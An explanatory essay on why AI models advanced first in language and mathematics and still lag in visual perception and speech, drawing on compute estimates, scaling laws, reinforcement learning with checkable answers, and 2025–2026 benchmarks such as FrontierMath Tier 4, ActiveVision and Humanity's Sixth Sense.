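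Video gives a more direct test of Levine's argument. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Google's Veo 3 could solve a task by generating a video from a starting picture and a written instruction. In one test, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 produced a valid path in at least one of ten attempts on 78% of five-by-five mazes. Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier, did so on 14%.

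A model of camera footage can therefore do some planning, which counts against a strict version of Levine's claim. But allowing ten attempts is generous, and rewording the instruction changed the score on a symmetry task by 40 to 64 points. Language also contributed, because Veo 3 learned from text as well as video, and Google's software has a language model rewrite each instruction. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles in their collection. For mazes, they confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model, could not reliably find the path from the picture alone. Given the same mazes as typed characters, it beat Veo 3 on small ones but did worse on nine-by-nine ones.

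Specialised programs still do better than Veo 3 at older vision tasks such as tracing edges, where it scored 0.77 against their 0.90. Wiedemer and colleagues compare machine vision today with language processing a few years ago, when each task still had its own model. The comparison seems about right for perception. But sliding a circle through a maze is much simpler than proving a theorem, and no video model has shown the kind of reasoning a proof requires without help from text.

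Models therefore seem to have learned more from each example of text than from each picture, and text needed no labels. Text already had both advantages in 2005, when Google had its 1.8 trillion tokens. Fan and colleagues later overcame the weakness of pictures, but their image-only models passed CLIP only at 5 billion weights, about 80 times the size of AlexNet. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model of that size on 2 billion pictures takes more than 10^22 operations for a single pass. No laboratory could have run that in 2012, however many pictures it had.

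## Did computing power decide the order?

According to the compute explanation, neural networks took over each field once researchers had the computing power to train a good enough one. A university could train AlexNet in 2012, but GPT-3 took about 660,000 times as much compute, so it had to come later.

### Why graphics processors mattered

Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor has a few fast cores that work through the job piece by piece. A graphics processor has to colour millions of pixels at once, so it has hundreds of simpler cores that do the same operation on different numbers in parallel.

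Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared a 240-core gaming card with a dual-core processor. With a network of 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while the dual-core processor took more than a day. Across a range of network sizes, the card was 12 to 72 times faster, and the largest networks had the largest speedups.

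The main bottleneck was copying numbers between the computer's main memory and the graphics card. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables took about 20 milliseconds, of which only 0.5% was arithmetic and the rest was copying. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights on the card and sent the training examples over in large batches.

The card's memory then limited the size of the network. AlexNet was too big for one 3-gigabyte card, so Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton split it across two and trained it for five to six days. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they wrote that convolutional networks had been "prohibitively expensive to apply in large scale to high-resolution images". If ordinary processors were 12 to 72 times slower, the same training would have taken between two and thirteen months, and a network usually takes several attempts to get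 right. This estimate is rough because the 12-to-72 range comes from a different kind of network and an older card.

A rich company could train large networks without graphics processors. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled pictures, using 1,000 machines for three days. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics processors.

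AlexNet needed such hardware partly because its methods were inefficient by later standards. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a 44-fold saving in computation from 2019 methods. With those methods, the two cards would have needed about three hours, and ordinary processors up to about nine days.

### What researchers could afford

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* explains how to estimate the compute in a training run. AlexNet does about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture, and each step counts as two operations. Working backwards to adjust the weights triples the total. The training set had 1.2 million pictures, and the network went through it 90 times:

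0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

That is about 0.006 petaflop-days. An estimate from the running time of the two cards gives nearly the same answer.

| Years | Typical hardware for large runs | Petaflop-days per run | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–14 | 1–8 graphics processors | 0.001–0.1 | AlexNet (0.006) |
| 2014–16 | 10–100 graphics processors | 0.1–10 | Baidu's Deep Speech 2 recogniser (about 0.3) |
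| 2016–17 | Larger clusters and specialised chips | Above 10 in some cases | Google's neural translation system (79) |

Translation seems to fit the compute explanation well, since OpenAI estimated that Google's 2016 system used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That figure is partly a guess. OpenAI multiplied the estimate for a smaller experiment by about 32 because the version in Google's product was trained on far more text.

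Limited computing power also helps explain why Google did so little in 2005 to train neural networks on its 1.8 trillion tokens of text. One pass through that text with a network the size of AlexNet would take about 6.5 × 10^20 operations, or roughly 21 years on AlexNet's two graphics cards. Raina and colleagues noted in 2009 that simple models were beating complex ones at language modelling and spelling correction because researchers could train the simple ones on far more text.

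By the middle of the 2010s, laboratories had enough computing power for much of what came later. BERT's larger version took about 3.2 petaflop-days to train, well within the range for 2014 to 2016. A good laboratory had the computing power to train it two years before Google published it, but the transformer had not yet been invented. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days, hundreds of times more than the top of that range, and no laboratory was training anything close to that size in 2016.

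### Similar budgets until 2020

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of hundreds of models. The table shows the largest neural network in each field by the end of selected years. It leaves out a simpler statistical language model from 2014 and a 2016 project that trained 12,800 small vision networks in search of a good design.

| By the end of | Largest vision model (FLOP) | Largest language model (FLOP) | Language ÷ vision |
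|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google's unlabelled-picture network, 6.0 × 10^17 | Johns Hopkins recurrent network, 5.4 × 10^16 | 0.09 |
| 2014 | VGG16, 1.2 × 10^19 | Google's Seq2Seq translator, 5.6 × 10^19 | 5 |
| 2016 | Xception, 4.4 × 10^20 | Google's neural translation system, 6.6 × 10^21 | 15 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt, 8.7 × 10^21 | Google's neural translation system, 6.6 × 10^21 | 0.8 |
| 2019 | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10^22 | T5, 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.3 |
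| 2020 | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10^22 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 | 12 |
| 2022 | CoCa, 7.3 × 10^22 | Minerva, 2.7 × 10^24 | 37 |

Epoch AI concludes that the largest vision and language models used similar compute before 2020. The similarity was loose, with the ratio ranging from 0.09 to 15, but neither field had a lasting advantage. Language models then moved ahead, and standalone vision models never caught up. Google's ViT-22B, from February 2023, still used less compute than GPT-3. GPT-4, which could accept images as well as text, came out a month later and used about 110 times as much compute as ViT-22B.

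Epoch AI also counts two larger systems from 2024 as vision models. One contains a language model with 72 billion weights. The other, Meta's video generator Movie Gen, used about 1/24 as much compute as the largest language model Meta released that year.

In 2012 vision had about eleven times as much compute as language. That advantage was gone by January 2013, when Google described a language model trained with more than five times AlexNet's compute. Neural networks still took almost four more years to transform everyday translation, and five to match people on SQuAD. The difference in compute alone therefore doesn't explain why language lagged in those years, but language may still have needed more compute than vision to get comparable results from the methods of the time.

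### Did compute cause language's success or follow it?

Language models succeeded on the reading tests before they used large amounts of compute. The original transformer used only about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet, and about 1/900 as much as Google's 2016 translation system. BERT used about 3% as much as ResNeXt, a vision model published five months earlier. These figures support Epoch AI's view that language models grew later because transformers had succeeded.

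It is unclear how much less training compute the transformer needed than Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation system. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the transformer beat Seq2Seq with 61 times less. But an earlier OpenAI list gives the two systems almost equal compute, and Epoch AI's estimates imply an eightfold saving. The three sources probably cover different versions of the systems.

Spending then rose quickly. OpenAI's first GPT, in June 2018, took 1.8 × 10^19 operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 17,000 times as many less than two years later. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found that training compute was doubling about every six months, compared with 3.4 months in OpenAI's smaller sample. If compute had doubled every six months from AlexNet onward, it would have reached GPT-3's level in 2022, but OpenAI reached it two years earlier because it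 decided to spend the money.

Henighan and colleagues write that scaling laws partly motivated GPT-3. Smaller models had improved predictably with size, so OpenAI paid for a large one before it knew the result. The smaller versions of GPT-3 were close to useless at arithmetic, which is good evidence that scale itself made a difference. Compute was therefore a cause of general language ability, but laboratories were willing to buy it because transformers had already done well.

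Vision models might not have become general-purpose even with as much compute as GPT-3. ViT-22B used about 60% of GPT-3's compute, but on its own it turns pictures into labels or lists of numbers and can't be given a new task in words.

### The same formula, different exponents

Language may lead because extra compute improves results more for text than for pictures or sound. Henighan and colleagues provide the widest comparison. The last column below uses their exponents to show how much compute must grow to halve the removable part of the loss. That factor is 2^(1/a), where a is the exponent.

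| Training data | Exponent for compute | Extra compute to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 8 by 8 pixels | 0.19 | 38-fold |
| Pictures, 16 by 16 pixels | 0.16 | 76-fold |
| Pictures, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.10 | about 1,000-fold |
| Video | 0.14 | 140-fold |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 59-fold |
| Text | 0.048 | not comparable, as the fit has no floor |

The three rows for pictures use the same photographs at different sizes, yet their exponents differ by almost a factor of two, so vision has no single exponent to compare with one for language. A later image generator, *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), predicts a picture at successively finer scales instead of pixel by pixel. Its exponents were 0.13 and 0.16, depending on which part of the loss the researchers counted, though those fits also have no floor.

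The best model size grew at much the same rate for every kind of data, roughly as compute to the power 0.7. With ten times the compute, Henighan and colleagues would therefore have made the model about five times larger and trained it on twice as many tokens. But transformers for pictures and mathematics worked best when they were much deeper and narrower than those for language.

Later work corrected the advice about size. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, point out that the earlier study used losses from partway through long training runs to stand in for shorter runs, which makes large models look better than they are. They trained separate models at each computing budget and found that a model of 32-by-32 pictures should be trained on more than 400 pixels per weight, compared with the usual figure of about 20 tokens per weight for text.

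The fitted floors also need careful interpretation. A mathematics problem has one right answer, so a perfect model's loss would be zero. But Henighan and colleagues estimated a floor of 0.14 when they varied compute and 0.28 when they varied model size.

A lower loss also means different things for pictures and text. Henighan and colleagues estimated that a 32-by-32 thumbnail contains about 6,800 nats of detail that no model could predict from the earlier pixels. Their best models gained only about 8 nats of information about a picture from its caption, roughly the amount in two or three words. These figures fit Kaiming He and colleagues' point that a network trained to predict pixels learns a lot that matters little for recognising objects.

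### Learning a language from sound

Speech allows a fairer comparison with text, because researchers can test a speech model and a text model on the same sentences, spoken for one and written for the other. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained more than 50 transformers on audio alone and compared them with Pythia, an existing family of text models.

A separate network first turned the sound into tokens by describing the audio 25 times a second and matching each description to the nearest of 500 standard sounds. The speech models, with 20 million to 823 million weights, then learned to predict the next token. They trained on about 160,000 hours of English speech, which came to 10.9 billion tokens. At 150 words a minute, that is seven or eight tokens per word.

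The speech and text models took three tests, and guessing scores 50% on each. In the grammar test, a model has to judge which of two sentences is more probable, where only one is grammatical. In the story test, it gets the first four sentences of a short story and has to choose the sensible ending from two options. The topic test is an easier version of the story test, in which the wrong ending comes from an unrelated story.

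On each test, the best score at a given level of compute followed a power law until it began to level off:

score ∝ C^γ

For grammar, γ was 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. Ten times more compute therefore multiplies a text model's score by 10^0.066, a rise of about 16%. A speech model needs 10^(0.066/0.021), or about 1,400, times more compute for the same rise.

| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Ratio | Speech's equivalent of doubling text compute | Speech's equivalent of ten times text compute |
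|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 3.14 | 9-fold | 1,400-fold |
| Topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | 1.56 | 3-fold | 36-fold |
| Story | 0.046 | 0.017 | 2.7 | 6.5-fold | 500-fold |

The ratio of 3.14 is an exponent, not a fixed multiplier, so speech falls further behind as the gain gets bigger. A gain that requires a hundredfold increase in compute for text would require an almost two-million-fold increase for speech. Cuervo and Marxer say speech scales "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly", but that figure holds only for a tenfold increase in text compute.

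The long sequences of sound tokens can't fully explain this. If speech differed only in needing eight times as many tokens for the same content, it would require a fixed multiple more compute and the exponents would match. Long sequences may still hurt performance in another way, because the models could take in only about a dozen spoken sentences at once. Cuervo and Marxer tried packing common runs of sounds into single tokens. The loss then fell faster with compute, but the test scores improved more slowly, and hardly at all on the story test.

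Better data helped more. Audiobook plots develop over too many pages for these models to follow, so the researchers had software read out 72,000 hours of very short stories. Speech models of every size did better on the story and topic tests when trained on these recordings, even when the tests used other voices.

The exponents are reported to two or three digits, but they are less certain than that. A model that has learned nothing still scores 50%, so a power law fitted to the raw score is an odd measure of progress. Fitting only the part of the score above chance could change the ratios. Cuervo and Marxer also warn that extrapolations will be too optimistic because scores level off, and that the Pythia models were trained on more text than was efficient for their size. Text models trained more efficiently would probably be further ahead.

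### Starting from a text model

Cuervo and Marxer thought it would be better to start from a text model than to train a model to learn a language from sound. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*. They took models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, already trained on text, and continued training them on a mixture of speech, text and interleaved passages, in which a sentence switches between text and sound. For example, "the cat" might appear as text, the next few words as sound tokens and "the mat" as text again. To predict what follows a switch, the model has to connect the sound of a word with its spelling.

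| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Grammar | Story | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuervo and Marxer's best, speech only | 4 × 10^20 | 61.3% | 56.7% | 78.0% |
| Maimon and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model | 7 × 10^20, after the text stage | 59.8% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Pythia, tested on text | 1.2 × 10^22 | 80.0% | 76.2% | 97.5% |

Scores on the story and topic tests rose by about ten points, and in smaller experiments they climbed faster with compute than Cuervo and Marxer's results predict. Grammar scores did not improve. Part of the story score came from a familiar voice, because the same synthetic speaker had read both the test and some of the training stories. With four other voices, the score was 60.3%. The same model scored 72.5% when given those stories as text, so it still handled written language better than speech.

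The best balance between model size and training data changed too. For a budget of 2 × 10^20 operations, Cuervo and Marxer's formula gives an optimum of 463 million weights and 72 billion tokens. Maimon and colleagues got their best result from a model about 16 times larger, trained on only 4.2 billion tokens. Text training had already given the larger model most of the knowledge it needed.

That knowledge came from the text model's own training, which Maimon and colleagues leave out of their compute figures because anyone can download the model. If the model was trained on as much text as the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 in Epoch AI's list, its training took about 8 × 10^23 operations, over a thousand times more than the speech stage. The speech stage needed so little compute because the text model had already been trained. This hardly matters to a laboratory that wants a speech model today,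 but it means the result doesn't show speech catching up with text as a source of knowledge.

### When compute is the limit

Compute is the binding limit when more of it, with the same methods and enough data, would bring a large improvement. Vision was close to this in 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that memory and training time were the main limits on AlexNet's size, and that their results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Language models were in the same position after 2018, when they had transformers and far more text than anyone had used. They were not in that position in 2014, because recurrent networks gained too little from extra compute.

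Models that learn from speech alone are limited by data as well as compute. At an exponent of 0.021, raising Cuervo and Marxer's best grammar score to the text model's 80% would take about 320,000 times as much compute, or 1.3 × 10^26 operations. That is a long extrapolation, but that much compute is now feasible. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations. But Cuervo and Marxer found that data should grow in step with model size. Even if the model trained on every recording seven or eight times, as their best one did, it would need roughly 90 million hours of speech, more than a hundred times the collection used to train Whisper.

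By contrast, the web has more than enough pictures to train models that predict images pixel by pixel, and Yan and colleagues conclude that compute limits this method. They project that it would reach 80% accuracy on ImageNet at about 10^24 operations and expect this to become feasible within five years. In one small test, their formula predicted 46.39% accuracy for a model with five times more compute than those used to fit it, and the model then scored 46.41%. But the largest language models already use hundreds of times more than 10^24 operations. Laboratories have little reason to use even that much on predicting pixels, because masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden patches, reach similar accuracy with about a two-thousandth of the compute.

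## Why do models that prove theorems still misread pictures?

By 2026 a single model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could take both text and pictures as input. Its answers to both come from the same training run, so total compute can't explain why it does research mathematics but miscounts objects in a photograph. A popular explanation is that laboratories now train models on problems that a program can mark, a method that became important around 2024. Such problems are easiest to find in mathematics and code.

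### How checkable feedback works

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training program makes successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a widely used version of this method in 2024.

The training program picks a problem whose answer it already has, say 12. The model writes eight attempts, each with its working and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. A marking program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its answer is 12 and 0 if it isn't, and the training program then compares each attempt with the rest:

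A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of all eight rewards. If two of the eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program then changes the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

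Nobody has to write out a solution, so the model can find ways of working that no one showed it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied the method to a model straight after pretraining and raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Early in training, the model may fail all eight attempts at a problem. No attempt is then better than the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally. The marking program also checks only the final answer, so it rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument.

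Mathematics and code suit this kind of training well because a computer can check the answers. It can compare two numbers almost instantly, run software against a set of tests, or check a proof line by line if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean. It can repeat these checks millions of times by the same standard.

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which says that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five things that make a task checkable: people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote the same year that "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can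 verify," using "Software 2.0" to mean neural networks rather than programs people write by hand. He adds that the model must also be able to start again after each attempt and make many attempts. He thinks AI progress is so uneven because some tasks meet these conditions better than others.

"Law" is too strong a word for it, since nobody has a scale for how checkable a task is. The evidence for it is also biased, because researchers mostly measure progress on tasks that a program can grade.

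### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

FrontierMath, a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how fast AI can improve in a field where answers can be checked. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its hardest part, Tier 4. Each spent several weeks on a question in their own field and condensed the result into a problem whose answer a program can check, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. A model answers by submitting a Python function that returns the solution.

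Tier 4 first had 50 problems, and Epoch AI kept 48 of them private for scoring (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). When it came out on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives a score of 6.3%, or three problems, for OpenAI's o4-mini five days later. Epoch AI warned on its page that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. GPT-5 Pro then solved six, or 13%, in a comparison by Epoch AI (*FrontierMath Tier 4*).

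By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 83.0%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 90.2%, and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved.

The test changed between the two scores. OpenAI found more errors than it expected, and after an audit Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026. That left 43 problems, two of them public, and the 97.6% score is 40 correct out of the 41 that aren't public. The errors can't account for much of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, three correct answers out of the other 31 would have given a starting score of only about 10%.

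Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Claude Fable 5 came close to OpenAI's models without that access, so there is less reason to be cautious about the improvement.

It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from checkable feedback, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining and reinforcement learning together and doesn't separate their effects. The problems do show the drawback of marking only final answers, since early solutions relied on true assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem the models solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

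A perfect check doesn't make a problem easy, either. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, each of which a model must prove or disprove in Lean within a fixed budget. Lean can check every proof automatically, yet Astra solved only two of the problems. The set includes only problems still open in August 2026, so it leaves out any that AI had solved before then.

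Checkability also doesn't explain why good models have different strengths. Code is about as easy to check as mathematics, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra holds the record for mathematics but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software, scoring 164 to Fable's 167 on Epoch AI's index. What a laboratory chooses to train on probably matters too.

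### Four tests of looking

In 2026, researchers published several tests of picture tasks that most people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2026) introduced the ActiveVision test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tested what models infer from a scene at a glance, and *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) covered basic skills such as counting and following lines. Humanity's First Exam, the test with the coffee mugs, mixes pictures and text.

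| Test | Questions | People | Best model | Did models' mistakes affect which questions went in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision (July) | 85 | 96.1% | GPT-5.5, 10.6% | Not question by question, but the researchers designed the tasks to defeat a single glance |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense (October) | 522 | 93.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% | No, human reviewers chose them |
| HumanSightBench (November) | 2,876 | Three people had to answer every question correctly | GPT-6 Astra, 65.6%, with three tries | Yes, the researchers removed questions that models found easy |
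| Humanity's First Exam (November) | 544 | Chosen to be easy for people | GPT-6.2 Astra, 92.4%, when it had to be right every time | Yes, at least one of five models had to get the original question wrong |

The scores in the table are not comparable, because the scoring rules range from very lenient to very strict. If researchers remove questions that models can answer, that also lowers the scores. HumanSightBench and Humanity's First Exam are therefore better evidence of which kinds of mistakes models make than of how often they make them.

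ActiveVision has the widest gap. For each question, a program draws a shape whose properties it knows exactly, and an image generator turns the drawing into something like a photograph. For example, a tangle of curves becomes ropes on driftwood. The model then has to count the separate loops, follow one rope to its end, or find the shapes that match a template. Three people took about half a minute per question.

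GPT-5.5 got 9 of the 85 questions right and scored zero on 11 of 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5 got three right. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% whether or not it received the picture. With reasoning at the maximum, it scored 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per question. Zhang and colleagues found that the models undercounted crowded scenes and usually lost track of a path within the first step or two. When asked to spot differences between two panels, the models tended to answer that there were none.

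The 10.6% figure comes from only 85 questions, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 6% to 19%. The result is also out of date as a measure of the best models, because all the models tested (GPT-5.5, two Claude Opus models, Claude Fable 5 and two Gemini models) are older than GPT-6 Astra.

Humanity's Sixth Sense tests 25 newer models from eight companies. Typical questions ask whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why a man in a video stops running after a bus. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and human reviewers kept 522 after three rounds. When Guo and colleagues withheld the pictures and videos, Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, so Astra was not simply guessing from the wording.

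Models did worst at counting in HumanSightBench, where one question asks how many eggs three trays can hold. No model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right, even when one correct answer in three tries was enough. Astra scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart. Su and colleagues tested eight models, including two from OpenAI and several from Chinese companies, but none from Anthropic or Google.

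On Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers, across 18 models, to visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting. Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 questions, so those questions would account for 58% of the errors if pictures made no difference. They account for at least 73%, which means the error rate on questions with pictures was about twice the rate on text-only questions.

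Models don't always do worse than people on pictures, though. Some questions about real images in *FlowBench* ask whether one object is within a given distance of another. People answered 71.3% of these correctly, while Astra answered 85.6% correctly. When a question asked people to imagine a move, they often answered as if nothing in the scene had moved. On FlowBench's simulated scenes, people did better than the untrained versions of all the models.

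### Seeing badly or reasoning badly?

A wrong answer about a picture can come from misreading it or from reasoning badly about a correct reading. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something that the picture doesn't show, and only 5% to logic. Perception's share was this high even though they had excluded any question that a sharp close-up would answer. Their inference category also includes overlooking a decisive visual clue, which accounts for 21% of all failures. Counting those failures as perception would raise its share to about 74%.

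*TuringSpace* (2026) reached a similar result with interactive puzzles like those that websites use to keep out bots. Misreading the screen caused 57.1% of leading models' failures, while errors in clicking and dragging caused only 7.4%. The most common mistake for every model was misjudging depth. Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 56 more of the 375 attempts than Astra did, and perception errors accounted for 39 of those 56, so better perception explains most of Astra's lead.

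*Lost in Perception* (2026) used a more direct method than sorting errors after the fact, which always involves judgement. When a model had misread the diagram in a physics or geometry problem, the researchers gave it a checked description of what the diagram showed. The models then solved a substantial fraction of the problems they had failed, though not all of them, which is good evidence that perception had limited their performance. The experiment covered five models, none of them leading commercial ones.

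A general weakness at whatever people find obvious probably doesn't explain why models misread pictures, because one model has nearly matched people on SimpleBench, a text-only test made up of trick questions about everyday situations. The test was designed to cover an area where ordinary people beat AI. Nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The site has since crossed out its claim that people still lead.

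Extra reasoning also helps less with pictures. If a model has counted four mugs where there are five, reasoning longer from that count won't help. Kelly and colleagues found far smaller gains from extra reasoning on visual questions than on text and symbols. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, more reasoning usually raised Astra's score, but raising the reasoning setting one level above "high" lowered it from 64% to 50% on questions about what had happened before a scene.

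Looking again helps models read pictures. Guo and colleagues put models inside coding tools that let them crop and enlarge images, and two Claude models gained 16.5 and 20.5 percentage points. Mistakes about objects and sizes became less common, but mistakes about depth fell only from 102 to 101, probably because enlarging a flat picture adds no information about distance.

Claude Fable 5's score on ActiveVision rose from 3.5% to 50.6% when it could write its own image-analysis programs. It used its skill at coding to make up for its weakness at reading images. Each question took 14 minutes and cost $7.63, and the model still made mistakes that looking at its own output would have revealed. In one maze, a Claude model's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path, and the model accepted the result.

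### The same question, spoken and written

Speech allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can give a model the same question as text and as sound. The drop in score from text to speech is called the modality gap, and Maimon and colleagues' speech model had one on the story test.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found a bigger gap in December 2024 with Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly in writing, but the version that listens and speaks got only 66%. Accuracy fell very little when one program transcribed the question, GPT-4o answered it, and another program read out the reply. The recordings therefore contained everything GPT-4o needed, and the speech version did worse because of how it used them.

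Inside a model, every token becomes a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Ideally, the spoken word "cat" would end up with much the same numbers as the written one, since the model learned most of what it knows from writing. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared these lists in several speech models and found that the more alike the speech and text lists were, the smaller the gap between speech and text scores. That is only a correlation, but the researchers also improved some answers by directly adjusting the numbers for important spoken words.

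Newer training methods are meant to make the match closer. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) trains the speech model to reproduce the probabilities that the original text model gives to each next token. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, with one reward when the model's internal numbers for a spoken question resemble those for the written version, and another when its answer agrees in meaning with a good written answer. This second method narrowed the gap considerably in models of about 7 billion weights.

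Both methods depend on a spoken question having a written equivalent. A transcript loses the tone of voice but keeps almost everything needed to answer. A photograph has no such equivalent. Zhang and colleagues point out that twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, far more than any caption would mention. Matching pictures to text should therefore help a model recognise a dog, but may not help it count dots.

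### The image encoder

Most models that answer questions about pictures began as language models. Developers add an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into a series of tokens, and then train the language model to use these tokens alongside words. People move their eyes as they work through a problem, but in the simplest design the encoder processes the picture once, before the language model starts reasoning, and can't go back for detail that turns out to matter.

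This could explain why cropping and enlarging help, since the encoder processes each new crop afresh. But Zhang and colleagues note that a language model can still shift its attention among the image tokens as it reasons, so it may still be able to examine an image closely even if the image is encoded only once.

The image encoder may already capture the detail that the full model misses. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested image encoders alone on tasks such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera, then gave the same tasks to full models built on those encoders. The full models did much worse, sometimes hardly better than chance, and the paper traced most of the loss to the language model. This resembles what happened with speech, where the information reached the model but the model failed to use it. The result suggests that a better encoder would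 not be enough.

### Captions that leave things out

Much of the training data that connects pictures with words comes from captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows. A caption for a photo of a room rarely records that there are eleven chairs or that the third is turned to the left. Training on captions therefore does little to teach a model to detect such details.

This explanation fits the mistakes models make. Models are good at recognising things and reading charts, which the web has plenty of text about, and bad at counting, tracing and judging depth. The explanation is also consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that an image network improved on charts and documents after training only on pictures of them.

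Su and colleagues are right, however, that only a training experiment, not a low score, can show whether more data would close a gap. The explanation also has to allow for fast improvement. On HumanSightBench's counting questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.7% and its successor, Astra, scored 27.5%. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, they scored 30.0% and 53.6%. OpenAI has not said what it changed, so the improvement could have come from better captions, more feedback or both.

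### Visual answers that a program can mark

Models may misread pictures because they get no feedback, but that feedback could be provided. A program can check a count, a colour or where a rope ends as easily as the answer to a sum. ActiveVision's generators can produce any number of pictures with exact answers. This task is almost ideal by Wei's criteria, yet the best model failed nine times in ten.

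Feedback does work on pictures when researchers try it. *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to draw boxes around objects. The reward depended on how well each box overlapped the correct one, so a near miss earned partial credit. The paper also used right-or-wrong rewards for naming similar kinds of object, such as species of flower. Accuracy on this naming task rose by 24.3 percentage points with only about 100 training pictures.

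So the verifier's law may describe what laboratories could do with vision more than what they have done. Better mathematics and code have obvious buyers, and code also helps build the next model, but few customers pay for counting loops of rope. The unevenness may partly reflect laboratories' priorities, which can't be predicted from checkability alone.

Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to build on. If a model solves a kind of problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain a success only about 8% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other 92% of groups. GPT-5.5 had no success on 11 of ActiveVision's tasks. Researchers can start with easier pictures, say three ropes instead of ten, but someone has to build the sequence from easy to hard. Schools and universities had already built one for mathematics, from arithmetic to research problems.

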